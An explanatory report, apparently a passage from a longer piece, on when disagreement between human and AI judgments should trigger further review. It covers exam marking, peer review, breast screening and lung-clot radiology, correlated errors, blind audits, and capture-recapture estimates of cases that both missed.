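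Disagreements also helped the researchers find faults in the marking instructions. One question offered half a point for drawing a thermodynamic cycle with the correct shape, but the instructions did not describe how the lines should curve. GPT-5.5 often gave the half point to sketches that curved the wrong way. Pathak and colleagues clarified the instructions for this and two other questions, told the AI to work page by page, and had it grade everything again. Across all the exams, the share of question parts with a gap of more than a point fell from 13% to 7%. The improvement might be smaller on a new exam, because the researchers revised the instructions after studying disagreements on the same papers.

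### Choosing between a human answer and an AI answer

Two related projects tested whether confidence can show when to prefer a human's answer to an AI's. Both recruited members of the public online and used tasks relevant to overseeing AI systems, such as checking facts and spotting deception.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions, and the majority answer from groups of people on 49.9%. The best confidence rules reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had only a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a rule that always chose correctly between them could have reached about 78%.

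Low confidence mostly identified questions that were hard for both the AI and people. On a subset where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people working without help were right 28.4% of the time, so sending those questions to a person would usually have made the answers worse. On the three sets of questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

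The second project had more to gain from combining answers, because its human and AI accuracies were closer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of them and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The people alone were right on 12.7%, and the AI alone on 15.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given an accuracy of 78.0%.

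The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of humans with an AI. For each one, they picked the selection rule that did best on the test questions, which should have biased the results upward. Even so, average accuracy was 0.3 points lower than using either the humans or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. That comparison is demanding because an organisation may not know in advance which will do better on a new task. Recalibrating the confidence scores made them more accurate overall but not much better at identifying errors.

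The totals help explain why this was so difficult. Exactly one side was right on 28.2% of questions, and the people were right on 45% of those, close to half. Disagreement would have identified all of these questions, along with some where the two sides gave different wrong answers, but it could not have shown which side to believe. Deciding that would require new information or another opinion.

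Neither project tried asking another person. If a reviewer picked the right answer on more than 55% of those 28.2%, and left the other answers unchanged, overall accuracy would be higher than the AI's alone. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, tiebreakers were right in 62% of disputes. The same rate here would give an overall accuracy of 67.3%, two points above Sonnet's, though the tasks and the people were different.

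### Rules that use both signals

The simplest combined rule escalates a dispute only when the AI is confident. It suits an organisation that acts on the human's answer by default. The safety net that Leibig and colleagues simulated works this way, as does the extra-reader service that Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) describe in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*. That service began as a pilot at one centre, expanded to several, and then went into full use.

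The AI's score seems to help rank disputed cases by how likely they are to be cancer. In the Scottish evaluation by de Vries and colleagues, reviewers found one cancer among the 449 women with the least suspicious AI flags, compared with one per 90 among the other women. The total of 11 cancers is too small to measure the difference precisely.

A more general rule ranks cases by how much a review is expected to reduce the loss. Take a woman whom the AI has flagged and the radiologist has cleared, and use the same losses as before: 50 for a missed cancer, 1 for a false alarm and 0.1 for a review. Suppose the reviewer upholds 60% of correct flags and 10% of false ones. If *p* is the woman's chance of cancer after both readings, the expected losses are:

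- clear her: 50*p*
- recall her: 1 − *p*
- review her case: 0.4 × 50*p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1

The calculation for a review has three terms: the cancers the reviewer wrongly dismisses, the false alarms the reviewer upholds, and the cost of the review.

| Chance of cancer | Loss if cleared | Loss if reviewed | Loss if recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 1.3% | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
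| 2.0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4.7% | 2.35 | 1.14 | 0.95 |

A review has the lowest expected loss when the chance of cancer is between about 0.7% and 3.8%. It helps most at around 2%, where clearing the woman and recalling her have about the same expected loss. There, a review lowers the expected loss by about 0.4 compared with the next best choice, twice as much as at 1.3%. The cases with the highest AI scores are not always the best ones to review, because some of those women should go straight to further examination. A programme that does not recall anyone on the AI's flag alone has to review those cases too.

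The reviewer's skill matters as much as the trigger. The London arbitrators upheld about 24% of the AI's correct flags on cancers that the original screening had missed, and about 26% of its flags on healthy women. At those rates, reviewing a woman with a 1.3% chance of cancer has an expected loss of 0.85, which is worse than clearing her without a review. A review would not be worthwhile at any other chance of cancer either.

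To use such a rule, a programme needs good estimates of *p* for each combination of AI score and human answer, and of how reviewers perform on each kind of dispute. It would have to make these estimates from its own cases, which could take years.

### Predicted disagreement in peer review

A large gap between a human's judgment and an AI's does not always mean that the human's opinion is worth asking for. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied this using peer review of scientific papers. To predict the score that reviewers gave a paper, an AI scores ten aspects of it, such as originality and clarity, and a human can be asked about only a few of them.

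Under a linear model, the value of asking a human about one aspect is roughly:

(effect on the final score)² × (variation in the human's opinion that the AI's scores cannot predict)

Suppose the AI rates every paper's clarity exactly two points higher than a human would. The gap is large, but we can work out the human's score by subtracting two, without asking anyone. Now suppose the AI gives every paper the same originality score, while human scores vary widely around it. The average gap may be smaller, but asking the human adds much more information.

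The researchers tested several rules for selecting which aspects of a paper humans should assess, using 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and AI scores from three language models. With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, predictions missed the average reviewer score by about 0.70 on a ten-point scale. Using human opinions on all ten aspects reduced the error to 0.48, and human opinions on three aspects chosen by the formula did just as well when combined with the AI's scores. When humans could assess only two aspects, choosing those with the largest predicted disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 higher than the formula did. Choosing two or three aspects at random gave errors 0.08 to 0.17 higher than the formula, so choosing by predicted disagreement was little better than choosing at random.

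Disagreement can be uninformative when it is nearly constant. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected, so escalating every such dispute would have meant rereading nearly all the rejected papers. When asked directly for a final score, GPT-5-mini missed the reviewers' average by 1.87 points. A statistical model fitted to its scores for the ten aspects reduced the error to the 0.70 above, without any human input on the new papers.

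This is only indirect evidence about disagreement as a trigger. The rule used disagreement predicted by a model, whereas a programme with two independent readings can observe actual disagreement. The rule also selected aspects of a single paper rather than papers that needed another reviewer. A language model extracted the human opinions from existing reviews, and the scores in those same reviews were the prediction target, so the results are probably optimistic.

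When limited to three aspects per paper, the formula also did no better than a fixed list, because it picked the same three every time: the rigour of the evidence, originality and significance. It never chose ethics at any of the limits tested, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed ethics and so it explained little of the variation in scores. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always check such aspects, whatever the formula selects. In their tests, this added one question per paper and barely changed accuracy.

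## Errors that human and AI share

A system that escalates cases only when the human and the AI disagree cannot flag an error they share, such as a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI miss. How many errors go unflagged this way depends on how often the human and the AI are wrong on the same cases.

The case for escalating disagreements began with a human who errs on 20% of cases, an AI that errs on 10%, and independent errors. Suppose instead that the errors have a correlation *r*. At 0 they are independent, and at higher values they increasingly fall on the same cases. In a task with two possible answers:

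P(both wrong) = *ha* + *r* × √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *a*(1 − *a*))

If the human's error rate *h* is 0.2 and the AI's error rate *a* is 0.1, both are wrong on a share of cases equal to 0.02 + 0.12*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 5.6% of cases instead of the 2% expected with no correlation, and they disagree on about 19% of cases instead of 26%.

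| Correlation | Cases in dispute | Human wrong, disputed cases | Both wrong, agreed cases | Human errors that cause a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 69% | 2.7% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 71% | 4.2% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 77% | 6.9% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 93% | 10.4% | 54% |

The row for 0.1 matches the earlier example in which half the cases were easy and half were hard, so ordinary variation in difficulty is enough to produce some correlation.

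As human and AI errors became more correlated, programme staff who looked only at disputed cases would think the check was improving, because there would be fewer disputes and the human would be wrong in a larger share of them. But more errors would be in the agreed cases, which nobody reviews. If a reviewer who errs 20% of the time settles the disputes, the final error rate is 7.2% with independent errors and 9.4% with a correlation of 0.3.

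Disputes can also fall because the AI has improved, so a programme can't tell from the dispute rate alone whether human and AI errors have become more correlated. If the AI became perfect, disputes would fall to 20% of cases and every agreed answer would be right. If the AI's accuracy stayed the same and the correlation rose to 0.25, disputes would also fall to 20%, but 6.3% of the agreed answers would be wrong.

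### How much the errors overlap

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for at least one task. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot synthetic images of the kind someone might submit as legal evidence. People's accuracy on each image correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34. The correlation between models was 0.66 to 0.84, so a second AI would have been a much less independent check than a person.

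Vision researchers use a related measure called *error consistency*. In a task with two possible answers, it is the percentage reduction in disagreement compared with what independent errors would produce, written as a decimal. In the example, disagreement falls from 26% to 18.8%, so error consistency is 0.28. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and image-recognition models. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tested how viewers group shapes, the strongest models reached 0.54 to 0.59 with a panel of ten people, while pairs of people averaged 0.49. On that task, the strongest models' errors overlapped with people's at least as much as another person's would.

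The medical totals given earlier imply a correlation of about 0.2 for rectal cancer staging, based on only three shared errors. They imply about 0.4 for the Singapore consultants, who had the AI's output on screen. The figure is close to zero for the emergency X-rays, but that study's reference standard hid some shared errors.

Most of this evidence still favours pairing a person with a machine. In their study of the hybrid confirmation tree, Berger and colleagues found that people and machines agreed more often than their accuracy alone would predict in all six datasets. In five of the six, however, two people's answers were more closely related than a person's and the machine's.

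The overlap in errors may grow as AI improves. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied two machine classifiers that sorted 82,332 records of network traffic by threat severity. Each was wrong on slightly under 20% of records. Both were wrong on 13.4%, 3.5 times the share expected if their errors were independent. The two agreed on 57% of the records that the combined system got wrong.

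A larger version of one classifier was half a percentage point more accurate than a smaller version, but it disagreed with a second classifier less often (13.8% of records instead of 15.3%). The share of errors that occurred when the two classifiers agreed rose by 1.7 percentage points. These changes are small, and the researchers also changed the number of input features, so model size may not be the only cause. The two classifiers learned from the same data, so they probably shared more errors than a person and an AI would.

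### Fading disagreement about lung clots

Independence can also disappear because people get used to the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows the introduction of an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at eight sites of an academic health system. When the AI found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert with a heat map, so the radiologists' reports were not independent readings.

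Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations. Radiologists may have seen how flagged cases turned out and learned that the flags were usually right. They may instead have begun to defer to the AI and look less carefully, which psychologists call *automation bias*. The hospital's incentives, including fear of lawsuits, may also have encouraged them to agree. The first explanation would mean better decisions, while the others could mean that radiologists were accepting false alarms they would once have rejected.

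The flags themselves may also have changed. The AI flagged about 10.7% of scans, so accepting an extra 18% of the same flags should have raised the share of scans diagnosed with a clot by almost two percentage points. The researchers saw no clear change in the diagnosis rate over time, though it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month. They also say the AI's core functions stayed the same.

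Differences between radiologists don't settle the question. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. This could reflect blanket acceptance, but the median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month, which implies roughly seven AI-positive scans a year, so many could have rejected none by chance. Among those who disagreed most, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% and then rose to about 50% by the fifth year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest this could reflect a period of too much deference followed by a return to independent judgment.

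Patient deaths did not change noticeably after the AI was introduced, but this is a weak test. If half of the newly accepted flags were real clots and treatment reduced those patients' risk of death by 20 percentage points, the 30-day death rate among all scanned patients would fall by only about 0.2 points, from about 5%. With roughly 42,000 patients in each period, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

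Repeat scans provide more direct evidence, but there are few of them. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the AI had read, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the AI alone had flagged the first scan in only 26 of these patients. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 17 of the 26 had no clot and that eight had one. Even those eight clots may have formed after the first scan. Patients whose symptoms continue are also more likely to be scanned again. A clot that both the radiologist and the AI missed appears in these data only if the patient returns and someone finds it.

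### Counting the same evidence twice

To separate radiologists' own judgment from the AI's influence, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved radiologists' answers 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Radiologists' estimates improved when the AI predicted with confidence that disease was absent and worsened when its prediction was uncertain.

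Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that together explain this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 where 1 would be correct, compared with 0.88 for their own. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

If a disease affects 10% of patients and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it, that estimate taken alone is evidence for disease. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI usually gives much more than 30% when such a shadow means disease, the estimate should make the radiologist less worried. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence becomes more worried instead. In the experiment, when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates even though correctly combining the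 evidence would have lowered them.

A radiologist can mistake the AI's agreement for independent evidence when both are reacting to the same shadow. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this *correlation neglect* and model its effects. If the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, AI advice helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, but a strong enough one can still improve them. With high overlap, either the person or the AI should decide alone.

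Asking another person may not provide an independent opinion if that person has used the same AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this risk in forecasting, where many people can privately consult a single system that they all regard as authoritative. A tiebreaker who has consulted the AI can repeat its error in what looks like a second human opinion.

### The legal risk of overruling an AI

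Doctors may also avoid disagreeing with AI because it could count against them in court. A 2025 experiment presented mock jurors with a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or cancer, and varied what the AI had found. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
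|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct AI than for making the same mistake without AI. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong removed this penalty in the brain bleed case but reduced it only slightly in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), lead author Michael Bernstein attributes the penalty to a belief that AI "gets everything perfect".

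In a 2026 experiment, the same research team gave 282 mock jurors the brain-bleed case again, with a bleed that the AI had found and the radiologist had missed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird says the legal risk gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result.

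The effect may extend beyond American juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German adults and German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups considered rejecting its advice less reasonable than accepting it. When it had recommended a nonstandard dose, they considered accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. Rejecting the standard dose also meant departing from normal care, so the AI's advice may not fully explain why participants judged that choice less reasonable.

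These experiments measured opinions about invented cases in which the patient had already come to harm, so they don't show how often doctors change a report to avoid blame. But doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about legal risk when their judgment differed from an AI's. According to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

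### Recording the human answer first

The simplest protection is for the software to save and timestamp the person's answer before it shows the AI's. The programme then counts disagreements using these first answers and stores any later change separately. Lehnen and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's results only at the consensus meeting, after the first reading. The second mock-jury experiment suggests that reading first without the AI could also protect the radiologist in court.

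Such records would have helped to explain the lung-clot results. If radiologists' first answers had kept conflicting with the AI's while their final answers increasingly followed it, disagreement would have fallen because radiologists were changing their minds. Researchers could then have checked whether radiologists switched mainly when the AI was right, which would suggest learning, or just as readily when it was wrong, which would suggest deference.

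A reader who knows the AI will check their first answer may still become careless, which would make that answer less useful. A programme can test for this by mixing in old cases with known diagnoses, including some the AI gets wrong, and checking whether first answers become less accurate over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* also recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, so that disagreements remain visible in the patient's record.

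### Blind audits of agreed cases

Independent readings reduce the number of agreed errors but can't reveal those that remain. To find them, a programme has to have an auditor check a random sample of agreed cases. The auditor should not see either earlier answer, and the sample should include some disputed cases so that the auditor can't assume that two readers have already agreed.

In the running example, an audit of 200 agreed cases would contain about five errors if the human's and AI's errors were independent and about 14 if their correlation were 0.3. An audit can usually detect this difference if the auditor has a reliable reference standard. But an auditor who errs on 20% of cases would wrongly contradict about 37 correct answers in the sample with 14 real errors. Each contradiction therefore needs a further test or another review before it counts as an error.

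Audits are much less informative when errors are rare, as they are in screening. If an audit of 300 cases on which the human and AI agreed finds no errors, the true error rate among such cases could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

A programme can find more errors by also checking cases where the human and the AI agreed but the AI was unsure. McDonnell and colleagues sent a record to an analyst when both classifiers called it normal but their combined probabilities showed some uncertainty. This flagged 6.8% of all records. Assuming the analyst was always right, it reduced the share of records rated less severe than they were from 2.18% to 1.70%. This check can't catch errors that both classifiers were confident about, so a programme still needs the random sample.

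### Estimating what both missed

*Capture-recapture* estimates the number of missed cases from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. In screening, the two catches are the sick people whom the human found and those whom the AI found. If their errors are independent:

missed by both ≈ (found only by the human × found only by the AI) ÷ found by both

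Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, and the human misses 20% of them while the AI misses 10%. The programme can count everyone the human or the AI found, but not those both missed.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 720 | 756 |
| Found only by the human | 80 | 44 |
| Found only by the AI | 180 | 144 |
| Actually missed by both | 20 | 56 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 20 | 8 |

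With independent errors, 80 × 180 ÷ 720 gives the correct answer of 20. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 8 when the true number is 56. The method fails because it estimates the human's sensitivity using only the cases the AI found, and if those tend to be the easy ones, the human will also find most of them. In the second column, the human found 756 of the AI's 900 cases, or 84%, although the human's true sensitivity is 80%. Positive correlation thus makes both searches look more complete than they are, and the relative underestimate is largest when shared errors are most common.

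Separating easy cases from hard ones can correct some of this underestimate. If half of the 1,000 people are easy to diagnose and half are hard, with the error rates used earlier, the formula gives an estimate of 16 people missed by both the human and the AI, when the true number is 32. Applying it to each half separately gives the correct total, because errors are independent within each half. A breast screening programme could try this with groups based on breast density, but it would work only if density captures most of the difference in difficulty.

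The formula also requires confirmed diagnoses and independent readings, which the lung-clot study did not have. Per 10,000 scans, the radiologist and the AI both reported a clot in about 890, only the AI in 170, and only the radiologist in 160. From these counts, the formula would give an estimate of about 31 clots missed by both. False alarms among the 330 disputed scans raise that estimate, while the radiologists' access to the AI's answer lowers it, so it could be too high or too low.

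In breast screening, human readers and AI both miss many of the same cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI marked the right place in only 16 of 46 interval cancers. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the AI did so in three of 18. Capture-recapture can't estimate how many tumours are invisible to both a person and an AI on the image, because those tumours never enter any of the three counts in the formula. Finding these tumours requires a different test, such as MRI, or years of follow-up.
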